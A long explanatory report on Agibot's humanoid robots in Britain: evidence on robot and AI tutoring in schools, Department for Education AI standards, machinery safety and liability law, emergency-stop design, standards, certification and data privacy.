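Agibot's near-term targets are all indoors or nearly so. In June it expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots by the end of the year for semiconductor and car-part production, warehouses and commercial services. A robot that becomes reliable in those places will still need waterproof joints, stronger arms and a way to fall safely before it can work on a roof. Those changes require redesigning and testing the body, which takes much longer than updating the AI software. Robots are therefore likely to do dangerous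 indoor work with a remote operator, such as handling contaminated equipment, years before they do roofing.

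## Could humanoids teach children?

Agibot sells schools robots for pupils to program and steer, but it has not shown British schools one that teaches a class. In trials with short sessions and narrow tasks, small robots have taught young children new words about as well as tablets do. The Department for Education also expects AI products for pupils in England not to imitate people, which poses a difficulty for robots shaped like them.

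### What Agibot offers schools

The remark Richards reported, that humanoids could one day teach children, can mean several things. Pupils could study a robot by building, programming or steering it. A robot could assist a teacher by practising vocabulary with a few children while the teacher runs the lesson. Or a robot could be in charge of a whole class.

Nearly everything Agibot offers schools is for students to study. Martin Ma, its head of UK operations, gave a session for school leaders and curriculum planners at the Bett education show in January. According to the programme entry, *More than a robot* (Bett, 2026), the robots' programming tools, data collection and teleoperation help students build skills in coding, AI and engineering. The robot's need for an operator isn't a problem in such lessons, because students are there to learn how to operate it.

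AGIBOT (2026) lists four practical courses in its account of the show: developing applications, recording training data, assembling and debugging robots, and integrating them into larger systems. Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a technical secondary school in Shanghai already use these courses, which are for older students who may end up working in robotics. The company also announced a plan with the University of Cambridge to build training models that help robots learn more efficiently.

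The X2 Edu followed in July. AGIBOT describes it as a development platform for education, competitions and research, about 1.3 metres tall, with 29 degrees of freedom. Students can take it apart, rearrange its modules, add sensors or computers and write their own motion control. These features would suit a university robotics department but probably not a primary school.

For younger pupils, Agibot offers LinkCraft, a tool that requires no programming and that event organisers can also use. According to Bett's exhibitor listing for the X2, pupils can teach the robot a movement by demonstrating it and then coordinate several robots at once, and users can choose the robot's persona, voice and wake word (the word that makes it start listening). A school could use those features to set up a talking assistant, but somebody would still have to supply the lessons and check the answers.

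Before the London launch, KrASIA's report *Expedition A1 is a robot that can cook* suggested that Agibot's first robot could in future help children with homework and give good work a thumbs-up.

Studying robots seems to motivate pupils. *Game-Based and Gamified Robotics Education* (2026), a review of teaching that uses games, reports 92% engagement and 90% motivation in a course on line-following robots, which are usually small wheeled vehicles. It also includes a study in which children who programmed physical robots became more confident about science and technology than a control group. There is weaker evidence that pupils gain knowledge. In one study of a digital game, average test scores rose from 40% to 47%. None of these results depends on using a humanoid, and simple robot kits cost far less.

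Demand for such equipment may grow. ITPro's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* reports that new GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16, look set to include engineering and robotics. Schools would start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028, and the revised GCSEs would follow in phases from September 2029. Matt Wrack, leader of the teachers' union NASUWT, asked who would teach the new subjects and how the government would fund them. A robotics course needs a teacher who understands robots, so Agibot's first effect on British schools could well be more demand for specialist teachers.

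### What robots taught before chatbots

*Social Robots for Education*, a 2018 review by Belpaeme and colleagues, is the usual starting point for research on robot tutors. They gathered 101 papers and found an average benefit of about 0.7 standard deviations on tests of learning. If that were the true effect, a typical child in the robot group would score higher than about three-quarters of the comparison group. They concluded that robots could match human tutors on restricted tasks.

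That average is hard to apply to a school. The studies compared robots with different alternatives, and a robot that teaches better than a cartoon character on a screen may still teach worse than a teaching assistant. Many experiments were also brief. Children may have forgotten what they learned by the following week, or may have paid attention only because the robot was new to them.

Vogt and colleagues designed a much stricter test, published in 2019 as *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, as part of a European project called L2TOR. The study included 194 Dutch-speaking children aged five and six. Three groups were taught 34 English words over seven lessons: one with a tablet and a small humanoid called NAO that acted out the words with gestures, one with the tablet and a NAO that only pointed, and one with the tablet alone. A control group had no English lessons.

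All three taught groups learned more vocabulary than the control group and were still ahead a few weeks later. But the children with a robot did no better than those with only the tablet, and the gestures made no measurable difference.

An experimenter also helped the robot in that trial by telling the system when a child had spoken, because speech recognition was too unreliable for children of that age. Robotics researchers often go much further and let a hidden person choose the robot's words, a method called Wizard of Oz. This is a legitimate way to study how children react to a robot, but a school that buys the robot does not get a person to operate it.

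Smaller comparisons are consistent with the Dutch result. *ELLA* (2026) cites a study in which children aged four to six learned similar amounts from a robot, an adult and a tablet over two sessions, but strongly preferred the robot. That preference would matter a great deal if it made them come back for more lessons, but two sessions are too few to show whether it does.

Robots seem to do best when the task is simple. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026), a paper about a robot in a kindergarten, draws on earlier research to describe robots as better than on-screen characters and comparable to human teachers for simple tasks that need social interaction. It adds that researchers have used robots successfully in real schools and nurseries but still struggle to keep them working autonomously with children over long periods. By comparison, a teacher has to work with children for about 190 days a year.

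### Robots that talk through language models

Language models remove one of the limits of earlier robot tutors, whose developers had to write most of the dialogue in advance. Those robots could respond only to answers the developers had expected. *ELLA*, which describes a robot that uses generative AI to support early language at home, identifies this as a reason such robots were hard to use widely. A robot with a language model can make up a story about a child's own dog and ask a question about it. It can also get facts wrong or accept a wrong answer, and sound just as confident when it does.

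*Teachy Mini* (2026) tested one way to reduce that danger. The researchers used Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot, and gave its language model instructions on responsible tutoring, reference texts and software that tracked the lesson's progress. Twenty-four participants in higher education had a session on research methods with a robot. They judged Teachy Mini's behaviour significantly more responsible than that of a control robot, but learning, motivation and acceptance did not differ significantly.

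With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. If they were split evenly into two groups, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, far larger than most teaching methods achieve. An exploratory analysis that took learners' preferences into account suggested a learning benefit, but a larger trial would be needed to confirm it. The study also compared one robot with another, so it doesn't show whether either is better than a laptop running the same language model. Its participants were adults, and children may find it harder to sit still.

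Research in schools is at an earlier stage. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) describes a practical test of whether Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, could feasibly assist in an ordinary classroom at a German secondary school. Researchers need to establish feasibility before they test whether pupils learn more, and Agibot has not published even a feasibility test with British pupils.

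A more promising approach may be for the child to teach the robot. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) uses a robot that behaves like a fellow pupil, aiming to help children remember what they learn for longer. A child who explains a rule has to organise their thoughts first, and the robot's mistakes become part of the exercise. Present technology is better suited to this role than to teaching, because nobody expects a pupil to know everything.

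### Why a body might help, and why it might not

A robot in the same room as a child can look at the same picture, point to it and wait, as adults do when they teach small children words. Leyzberg and colleagues found in 2012 that people solving logic puzzles improved more when a robot advised them in person than when they got the same advice from a video of the robot. The learners were adults, but the experiment is useful because it varied the robot's presence while keeping the advice the same.

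Children don't always learn more from a more social robot. In *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, a 2015 experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, robots taught children about prime numbers. The children learned a significant amount from a robot with a plain manner, but not from one that used more social and adaptive behaviour. The livelier robot probably distracted them from the numbers, and an X2 that dances during a maths lesson could do the same.

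Novelty can also make a short trial look better than a year of lessons would. In the early 2000s, Kanda and colleagues placed English-speaking robots in a Japanese primary school for two weeks. Children crowded round them at first, but most lost interest after the first week. Those who kept talking to the robots improved their English, though they may already have been the keener pupils. A school could test for this effect fairly cheaply by hiring a robot for a day each month instead of five days in a row.

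Young children's speech is hard for machines to recognise. Their voices are higher, their pronunciation varies, they stop mid-sentence, and other children talk over them. Speech recognition has improved a lot since the Dutch trial, but a classroom is still among the worst places to use it. A class of seven-year-olds would also quickly stop paying attention to a robot tutor that went silent whenever the Wi-Fi dropped.

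A classroom teacher also has to keep order, such as by noticing two children fighting at the back while a third explains a fraction. Even if a robot's cameras recorded the fight, the robot would have no authority to stop it, since English law gives the power to discipline pupils to school staff. A robot working with one child avoids most of this difficulty, so tutoring is a more realistic goal than teaching a class.

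### The rival on a laptop

The British government has chosen software for tutoring. In January it announced AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year and would be available to schools by the end of 2027. The Department for Education's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* presents them as a complement to face-to-face teaching, not a replacement. Companies would develop the tools with teachers for pupils in Years 9 and 10 (aged 13 to 15), covering English, maths, science and modern languages. The department planned for up to eight companies to start testing in schools in the summer, under teachers' supervision, according to its *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. The government had chosen six by late June, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*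 (2026).

Ministers justify the AI tutoring plan with a figure from research on human tutors. One-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months on average, but in those studies a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult gave the lessons, as Chantler-Hicks (2026) points out in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*. Becky Francis, who heads the Education Endowment Foundation, the research charity behind the figure, said evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". The foundation has since opened a £2.5 million fund for research on how AI affects learning, including whether pupils use it in place of their own thinking, according to Kenney (2026) in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*.

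The early evidence on software is still better than any available for humanoids. In 2025 Google and the maths platform Eedi published an exploratory trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message that an AI model drafted and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils who had this help solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils whose tutors worked without AI. Because a person was in control throughout, the result supports supervised AI but provides little evidence about leaving a machine alone with a child.

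Software can do harm too. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did much better in maths practice, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The same would presumably apply to a robot, since pupils would learn no more from hearing a full solution than from reading one.

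Reviews that combine such studies also have gaps. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) examines ten earlier meta-analyses and finds that most concentrate on performance and mix different kinds of outcome. Few connect a tool's design to effects such as pupils' independence or how they take part socially. A physical robot might differ most from a laptop in these effects, for better or worse.

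The laptop is much cheaper than the robot. According to Chantler-Hicks, the foundation found that tutoring works best in half-hour sessions, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. A robot that gave ten sessions a day could tutor ten pupils five days a week for ten weeks. Hiring it for those 50 school days at £1,999 a day would cost £99,950, or almost £10,000 per pupil.

Buying makes much more sense. An X2 Ultra at about £37,600 that tutored three such blocks a year for three years would reach 90 pupils, at about £418 each. Paying an adult the minimum wage to supervise every session would add £318 per pupil. The school could save the £418 by having that adult do the tutoring, which is also the arrangement supported by evidence. A £300 laptop (assumed price) used on the same timetable would cost about £3 per pupil before the software licence. To justify its price, the robot would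 have to teach considerably better than the same software on a screen, and the Dutch trial found no advantage.

### The objections, and some answers

Amanda Sharkey, a robotics researcher at the University of Sheffield, set out the main ethical objections in her 2016 paper *Should We Welcome Robot Teachers?* She considered robots as classroom teachers, as companions, as machines that children look after, and as machines that a human teacher operates remotely. She concluded that there were good reasons not to welcome full robot teachers and that robot companions deserved a cautious welcome at best. She did not rule out robots that offer an educational experience children couldn't otherwise have.

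She worries about attachment because a robot can appear to care about a child without caring. A child who becomes attached to it may spend less time learning how people behave, including their moods and disagreements. Unlike the teddy bears that children love and outgrow, a robot can answer and remember what the child told it last week. In the study that *ELLA* cites, children strongly preferred the robot. That appeal could bring a child back to practise, but it could also make a lonely child prefer the robot to other children. The effect would depend largely on whether the robot took up twenty minutes a week or most of the school day.

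Sharkey also argues that a robot designed to seem understanding necessarily deceives to some degree. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher gives a partial answer. He argues that a robot that consistently acts as if it has feelings isn't deceiving anyone in the way that matters most, and that the serious wrong is hiding something, such as a recording function. His argument works better for adults than for five-year-olds, who can't be expected to know which parts are pretence. It also makes hidden teleoperation look worse, because a child may tell a robot a secret without knowing that an adult is listening through it.

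Open teleoperation would avoid that problem. In 2010, South Korea tried out English-teaching robots controlled by teachers in the Philippines. A remote teacher using an X2 could judge a child's answer far better than today's software, and pupils could know who was speaking. For most lessons, a video call would work just as well and cost almost nothing, so the robot would justify its price only in activities that need movement or pointing.

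Supporters also claim that robots have advantages over people. *ELLA* describes robots as consistent and non-judgmental, which may help a child who is embarrassed to speak a new language in front of others. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* cites research suggesting that a robot can assess pupils without bias about their gender, ethnicity or family income. This claim was more plausible when programmers wrote fixed marking rules. A language model learns biases from the human-written text it is trained on, so a school would need to test its particular model for bias.

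Whether children lose human contact depends on what the robot replaces. The class may get more human attention if the robot listens to children read while the teacher helps somebody who is struggling, but gets less if the school uses it to leave a teaching post empty. British ministers have ruled out the latter, at least in principle. Bailey (2026), an education minister, said in *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, that AI "should enhance not replace high quality teaching".

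### What people in Britain think

The most direct survey dates from 2012, when the European Commission's Eurobarometer polled almost 27,000 people across the European Union, which then included the United Kingdom. When asked where robots should be banned, 60% chose the care of children, elderly people and disabled people, and 34% chose education. Respondents had never talked to a chatbot, so opinion could have changed a lot since then, in either direction.

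Teachers raised more specific concerns in focus groups that Serholt and colleagues held in Sweden, Portugal and the United Kingdom. The discussions, reported in 2017, centred on privacy, the robot's role, its effects on children and who would be responsible for it. These concerns are close to Sharkey's objections, though teachers also have to deal with the practical consequences, such as a robot breaking down in the middle of a lesson.

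More recent British views concern software. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that tutors asked the government in June to consult them before it introduced AI tutoring, because they feared the tools would lack human oversight. Tutors have jobs to protect, but the government's own standards address the same concern about oversight.

Pupils had unusual influence on those standards. More than a thousand took part in discussions in schools in 2025, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a slide presentation on how the standards developed. Davies wrote in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) that many of the changes reflected what pupils had said, and suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet comply.

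### What the Department for Education requires

The department published its current standards for generative AI products on 19 January, three days before Agibot's session at BETT. Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026) reported that Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, mentioned high-profile cases suggesting a possible link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm. The standards apply only to England, since the other British nations run their own schools. They are guidance for suppliers and schools, but they refer to laws that bind both.

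The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) would cover a humanoid that uses generative AI to answer pupils' questions, but presumably not a robot that plays back a dance or that pupils program without a language model. The left and middle columns below summarise the document, and the right-hand column applies it to a talking X2.

| Area | What the department expects | How a talking X2 would do |
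|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | No names, characters or "I think" that suggest a person, except in short, justified role play | Fails with the personas Agibot advertises |
| Help with work | Hints first, and a full solution only after a real attempt | Could pass with suitable tutoring software |
| Time limits | A hard stop that only staff can lift | Easy to add |
| Records | Usage time and level of emotional engagement for each pupil | Difficult, because pupils share the robot |
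| Filtering | Reliable blocking of harmful content throughout a conversation | Unproven |
| Distress | Detection of warning signs and alerts to the school's safeguarding lead | Difficult in a noisy room |
| Manipulation | No flattery, pressure or attempts to prolong use | Depends on the software, and needs testing |
| Privacy | A notice children can understand, and no commercial reuse of their data without a lawful basis | Depends on the supplier and the contract |
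| Claims | Strong, transparent evidence for what the product can do | Fails until somebody runs a classroom trial |

Human likeness is the most serious obstacle, because it is the point of the product. TechRadar's *Los robots deberían entenderte, hablar contigo y trabajar para ti* (2026) reports that Agibot's Yan Xiong told the London audience robots could become similar to humans. It also describes the X2's animated eyes. The department's wording covers names, descriptions, avatars and characters but doesn't mention bodies. A supplier could argue that a nameless robot which says "this system suggests" complies. But that phrase would sound odd coming from a machine with a face, and the robot would lose much of the social presence that is supposed to justify its price.

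The exception for role play gives humanoids a better chance of being used in schools. The department gives language practice as its example, and language is also the subject in which researchers have tested robots most. A school could use an X2 as a French shopkeeper for fifteen minutes, with a clear beginning and end, and then switch the character off. This is much less ambitious than a robot teacher, but it fits the rules and the technology best.

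The record-keeping rule is harder to meet with a humanoid than with a laptop. Pupils log in to a laptop, so its software can tell them apart. A humanoid in a classroom picks up several children's voices at once and would have to recognise faces or voices to report on each child. It would then be collecting more sensitive data to meet a safety standard that also requires suppliers to keep data to a minimum. Schools could avoid this by having children use the robot one at a time and tap a card at the start.

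Speaking aloud also makes it harder to protect pupils' privacy. The department expects a product to tell a pupil, in suitable language, when it has blocked something and why. A screen can show this message to that pupil alone, but a robot might announce it to the whole class. If a child mentioned self-harm or trouble at home, the robot's microphones would have to pick up the remark, and the robot would need to alert a responsible adult quickly without repeating it in front of everyone.

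Filtering would need serious testing as well. In one test, Agibot's XBot-Omni model got nearly a third of the safety questions wrong. That test wasn't about pupils, and a commercial product could have extra filters, but the department asks for reliable protection throughout the conversation, even when pupils try to trick the system.

A school needs different safeguards if a person controls the robot. An operator who talks to pupils through it is an adult working with children and would presumably need the same background checks as a visiting tutor, so a head teacher who hires a robot for a day should ask who will control it. The 2026 edition of the national safeguarding guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, came into force on 1 September, according to Third Space Learning's *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education* (2026).

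Nurseries face stricter advice on images. In December the government told their staff never to upload identifiable photos of children to AI tools, according to the Department for Education's *New CCTV pilot and guidance to keep children safe in nurseries*. A robot that sends camera images to an AI model on a remote server would be very hard to reconcile with that instruction, even though staff wouldn't be uploading the images themselves. Under the guidance, a designated member of staff should also review all technology in use. The government plans to consult next year on making the guidance statutory.

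Schools mostly have to take suppliers' word for whether a product complies. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee that certification schemes for educational technology rely heavily on companies' own documents, with little independent checking of how the products behave. In September, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reported that a government-backed pilot had found most companies' claims about their products impossible to substantiate.

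The government now plans a certification scheme of its own. According to Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026), the department would run it and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools, which would seem to include the software in a robot tutor. Certification would focus on safety, so a certified robot could still teach poorly.

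A week after those proposals, an education minister, Paul Waugh, went further in answer to a question in Parliament, as Tes reported in *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Taken literally, the headline would rule out talking humanoids as well as the AI tutors that the same government is paying companies to develop. Ministers probably mean to exclude general chatbots but allow tools built to the department's standards. That would still exclude an X2 that chats about anything in a persona chosen by the school.

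## What must the robots comply with in Britain, and where does their data go?

A British shopping centre that hires an A3 for a day must keep visitors safe around the robot and is responsible for what its cameras and microphones capture. The hire firm, the importer and Agibot also have legal duties, but these don't replace the centre's. Compliance is harder than for an ordinary machine because switching the robot off can make it fall on somebody, and Agibot's privacy terms don't mention the United Kingdom.

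### From Shanghai to a shopping centre

The main law on supplying humanoid robots in Britain is *The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008* (UK Government, 2008). It covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves, so it would apply to an A3 that Agibot builds, Scancom imports and a hire firm rents to a shopping centre to greet visitors.

| Who | Role | Main duties |
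|---|---|---|
| Agibot | Manufacturer | Design and test a safe robot, compile a technical file, write instructions, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the mark |
| Scancom | Importer and distributor | Check that Agibot has done all this, and pass on the safety information |
| Hire firm | Supplier, and employer of any operator | Maintain the robot, supply it in safe condition, train the operator |
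| Shopping centre | User of the robot and occupier of the building | Assess the risks, choose a suitable spot, keep visitors at a safe distance |

Agibot counts as the manufacturer because the robot carries its name. If Scancom sold the A3 under its own brand, Scancom could take on the manufacturer's duties instead. A manufacturer may appoint a representative in the United Kingdom to carry out some or all of these duties.

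The robot must be safe in its intended use and in any other conditions the maker can reasonably foresee, such as children crowding round it in a shopping centre. AGIBOT's *User Manual X2* advises against using the robot in cramped or crowded places, but the company promotes its humanoids for exhibitions. A warning in a manual is unlikely to protect a maker that markets its robot for the situation it warns against.

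Great Britain accepts either the British UKCA mark or the European CE mark as the conformity mark, according to the guidance *Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008* (UK Government, 2025). Neither mark proves that an outside laboratory tested the robot. Agibot can do the checks itself and sign its own declaration, because humanoids aren't on the law's list of more hazardous machines, such as certain saws and presses, that may need an outside assessment.

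Importers can't rely on the mark alone. Suffolk County Council's *Guidance for Importing Machinery* (2024) tells them to check, before the goods arrive, that the maker followed the right procedure. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also gives importers and suppliers of work equipment, including those who hire it out, their own duty to make it safe as far as is reasonably practicable.

At the shopping centre, the main rules are the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998. Employers must choose equipment that suits the place and the job, keep it in good repair, train the people who use it, and make sure it has suitable stop controls. They must also check that it met the product rules when it was new. These duties also apply to anyone who controls the equipment, so the hire firm and the centre may both have them. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires the centre to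 protect people who don't work there, including shoppers. HSE enforces the product rules for machines used at work, but council inspectors usually enforce health and safety law in shops.

At trade fairs and similar demonstrations, the 2008 regulations let an exhibitor show a machine that doesn't yet comply, provided there is a notice saying so and the exhibitor takes adequate safety measures. Agibot could have used this exception at its London conference, though there is no sign that it needed to. A company that hires an A3 to draw people to its stand probably can't rely on it, because the hire firm has already supplied the robot for use. An agreement to transfer possession is enough to place a product on the market, even if nobody has bought it.

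Partners who alter the robots need to be even more careful, because the government's guidance treats a product as new, and requires it to meet the rules again, if a change substantially alters its performance, purpose or type. Changing an A3's costume wouldn't do that, but adding LiDAR, a gripper and software that lets the robot guide visitors by itself might well. The partner who did the work could then become the manufacturer. The partner's contract with Agibot should settle who assesses the finished machine.

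### Who pays if somebody gets hurt?

If the A3 topples onto a shopper, who is liable depends largely on why it fell. An operator who ignored the low-battery lights was probably negligent, and the operator's employer would normally have to pay. If the centre let visitors crowd round the robot without a barrier, the shopper could also claim against the centre under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957.

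If a faulty joint causes the injury, however, the shopper doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the shopper must show only that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and that the defect caused the injury. The shopper can claim against the maker or the company that imported the robot into the United Kingdom. Suing Scancom, as the importer, in a British court would be much easier than pursuing Agibot in Shanghai. A hire firm that bought an A3 directly from China could also be liable as an importer.

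The 1987 Act is less clear about software. A robot is plainly a product, and in practice so is the software it is delivered with. But if Agibot later sends an update and the robot starts to stumble, lawyers could argue about whether the update is a product. The maker can also try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge available at the time, a defence that may tempt makers of robots whose balance depends on a neural network. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced a review of product liability.

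An injured operator may also have a claim against their employer. An employer who supplies defective equipment is liable to an employee injured by it, even if someone else caused the defect, though the employer can then try to recover the money from the supplier. Most employers must carry insurance for injuries to staff. A venue would also be wise to check whether its public liability policy covers a walking robot. Insurers have very few accident records to base prices on.

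### What changes in January 2027

The British government has new powers over product safety but has so far used them cautiously for machinery. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 has been in force since 21 July 2025, with some exceptions, according to Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025), which explains that the Act mainly lets ministers make detailed rules later. Clarkslegal's *Product liability reform* says the Act makes no immediate sweeping change to product liability.

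Ministers used those powers in July 2026 because on 20 January 2027 the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on which the British rules are based. Without new legislation, Great Britain would have stopped accepting machines that met the new European requirements. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.)* (2026) calls this a "regulatory cliff edge". It also reports that 45 of the 48 organisations that answered the government's call for evidence wanted CE recognition to continue.

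*The Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (UK Government, 2026) lets makers sell CE-marked machines in Great Britain if they meet the new European requirements. Makers can also use the UKCA mark on machines that meet either those requirements or the existing British ones. An A3 that Agibot placed on the market before 20 January can stay on sale or hire if it complied at the time. For an A3 placed on the market later, a buyer should check that the CE declaration refers to the new regulation, not the old directive.

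The British requirements date from before anyone sold robots that learn. The European regulation adds rules for machines whose safety functions have "self-evolving" behaviour, and some of these machines will need an outside assessment. It's debatable whether the rules cover an A3. A balance controller stops the robot falling on people, so it might count as a safety function, but a neural network that Agibot trains before delivery and that doesn't change afterwards isn't evolving in the ordinary sense. A robot that keeps learning at the customer's site, as Agibot intends with its SOP software, fits the term "self-evolving" much better.

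In Great Britain, a manufacturer can avoid that question for now by using the existing UKCA route. The UK Government intends to introduce measures similar to the European ones "as soon as parliamentary time allows", which gives buyers no date to plan around.

Northern Ireland has no such gap, because the EU regulation applies there directly under the Windsor Framework, the agreement on trade between Great Britain, Northern Ireland and the EU. A hire firm that takes an A3 from Manchester to Belfast therefore needs a CE-marked robot, and a UKCA mark alone is not enough. If a British body carries out a required assessment, the robot also needs a UKNI mark beside the CE mark. HSE's Northern Irish counterpart will enforce the rules for robots used at work, and district councils will enforce them for other products.

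The EU has also amended the Machinery Regulation so that it fits better with the AI Act. The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that this amendment applies in Northern Ireland, but the rest of the amending law doesn't. A humanoid in Belfast may therefore have to meet European AI requirements that don't apply to the same robot in Glasgow.

### Why switching off a legged robot can be dangerous

The emergency stop on most factory machines makes them safe by cutting the power so that they stop moving. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so its knees and ankles can give way when the power goes off.

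If a 55 kg A3 toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it would reach the floor in little more than a second, and its head would land at about 26 km/h. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and fall differently, but a person standing within two metres would still have little time to move out of the way.

Even a four-legged robot can fall after an emergency stop. *Emergency stop procedures*, from the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics, warns that its quadruped's legs don't lock once the power is off. On a slope, stairs or a slippery floor, the robot may keep sliding or roll over, so people should check its posture before they approach.

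An emergency stop can either cut a machine's power at once (category 0) or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power (category 1). Category 1 suits a humanoid better because the robot can squat or lower itself before its motors lose power.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company reached this solution with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. An earlier safety controller was outside the robot, and Digit fell over if communication failed. Agility then put a safety computer inside the robot, separate from the main control system. If the main software makes a bad decision or the connection drops, this computer can bring Digit to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Staff also have a hand-held control unit.

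MIT Technology Review quotes Agility's Pras Velagapudi as saying that a robot could use the extra time to drop what it is carrying and get down on all fours before switching off. This delay is acceptable when a person walks too close, but much less so when the robot's arm is already pressing someone against a wall. Dropping the load could also hurt somebody. The robot needs to reach a stable position quickly without moving dangerously on the way, which is hard to guarantee if its main computer has failed.

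The X2's emergency stop is on its remote control, so anyone who needs to stop the robot must first find the operator. A hirer should ask where the A3's emergency stop is, who will carry it and what happens if its battery runs out. The hire firm should demonstrate a stop on a clear floor before the doors open, because the venue needs to know whether the robot squats or collapses to decide how far back to keep visitors.

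The robot could instead stop early enough to avoid contact, but it would then have to keep its distance from people, and an A3 that shakes hands with visitors can't stay two metres away from them. Melonie Wise, a robotics executive, argues in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that a humanoid's main value is in touching things in the world.

### A standard for factories, not shopping centres

Standards are voluntary, but if a maker follows one that the government has designated, inspectors presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a suitable standard, Agibot has to make its own case that an A3 is safe, and a buyer has less to compare it with.

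| Standard | What it covers | An A3 in a shopping centre |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 (2025) | Industrial robots | Outside it, because the public has access |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care and other service robots | The closest match, depending on the robot's job |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots that actively balance | Outside it, because a shopping centre isn't an industrial site |

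ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, excludes places open to the public from ISO 10218, its updated standard for industrial robots. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 also doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that need active control to stay upright. There is therefore no standard written for humanoids in warehouses.

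ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the group writing it, told MIT Technology Review that they want to standardise the goal and let makers choose how to reach it. That makes sense because one robot may squat and another may go down on all fours, but someone then has to test whether each maker's method works.

Work on the standard is moving slowly. The Serbian standards institute's listing, *ISO/WD 25785-1*, shows a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft under expert review. National standards bodies normally vote on a fuller draft after that, so publication could easily take another year or more. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

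Even the finished standard won't cover many of the dangerous jobs that robot makers often mention. DIN's list of exclusions includes nuclear sites, ionising radiation, underground work, explosive atmospheres, extreme climates and loads such as molten metal or acid. The jobs at Sellafield where robots already make sense would therefore need a separate safety case if a humanoid did them.

### Which Agibot robots have certificates?

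Agibot's most recently announced certifications are for the A3 Ultra, not the A3 it launched in London. In September, at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, AGIBOT (2026) announced that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland had awarded the A3 Ultra RED DA, RED NB and Safety AK certifications. Agibot added that the A2, X2, G2, C5 and D1 Max Pro had also gone through TÜV Rheinland's testing and certification.

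The standard A3 is missing from both lists, although it was the main attraction on Agibot's stand. A picture caption refers to certification for the whole "A Series", which could mislead customers. The A3 may have its own certificates or a valid declaration by Agibot, and the law doesn't require a press release about either. A hirer should still ask for the declaration for the exact model, because the Ultra's hardware differs from the standard A3's.

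In the certificates' names, "RED" is the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, "DA" presumably refers to its additional cybersecurity rules, and "NB" to an assessment by an outside notified body. Agibot doesn't explain in its release what Safety AK covers. Its product page for the older A2 Ultra lists CE-MD and CE-RED among that robot's certifications, along with Chinese and American ones.

According to a Robotics & Automation News (2025) report on Mornine, a rival humanoid, CE-MD covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety, while CE-RED covers the wireless equipment. EN 18031 covers cybersecurity and data protection, and the EU has enforced it since August 2025. A venue worried about the robot falling needs evidence on machinery safety, which a radio certificate doesn't provide.

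Certification is as urgent for the events Agibot plans to start with as for the factories it plans to enter later, because machinery law has no lower standard for events. Most visitors to a trade fair have had no safety training, whereas a factory can train everyone who comes near the robot.

### What the robot records and where it goes

William Shi told Gervasi that "the data generated in Europe stays here". He was explaining how Agibot might train robots in Europe, where local data would support local partners, so he may have meant recordings of robots at work. Agibot's privacy policies cover much more data and allow people in China to access some of it.

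Two privacy policies are relevant to the A3. AGIBOT's *LinkSoul Platform Privacy Policy* (2026) covers the online platform where owners set a robot's voice and personality. Depending on how the customer uses the robot, Agibot may collect data on people's facial features, body shape, voices, clothing, names and joint movements, as well as what they say. AGIBOT's *AimMaster Privacy Policy* (2026) covers remote operation and deployment, including robot logs, the text of some test conversations and any face images that customers upload. AGIBOT (2025) lists this policy among the A3's product documents.

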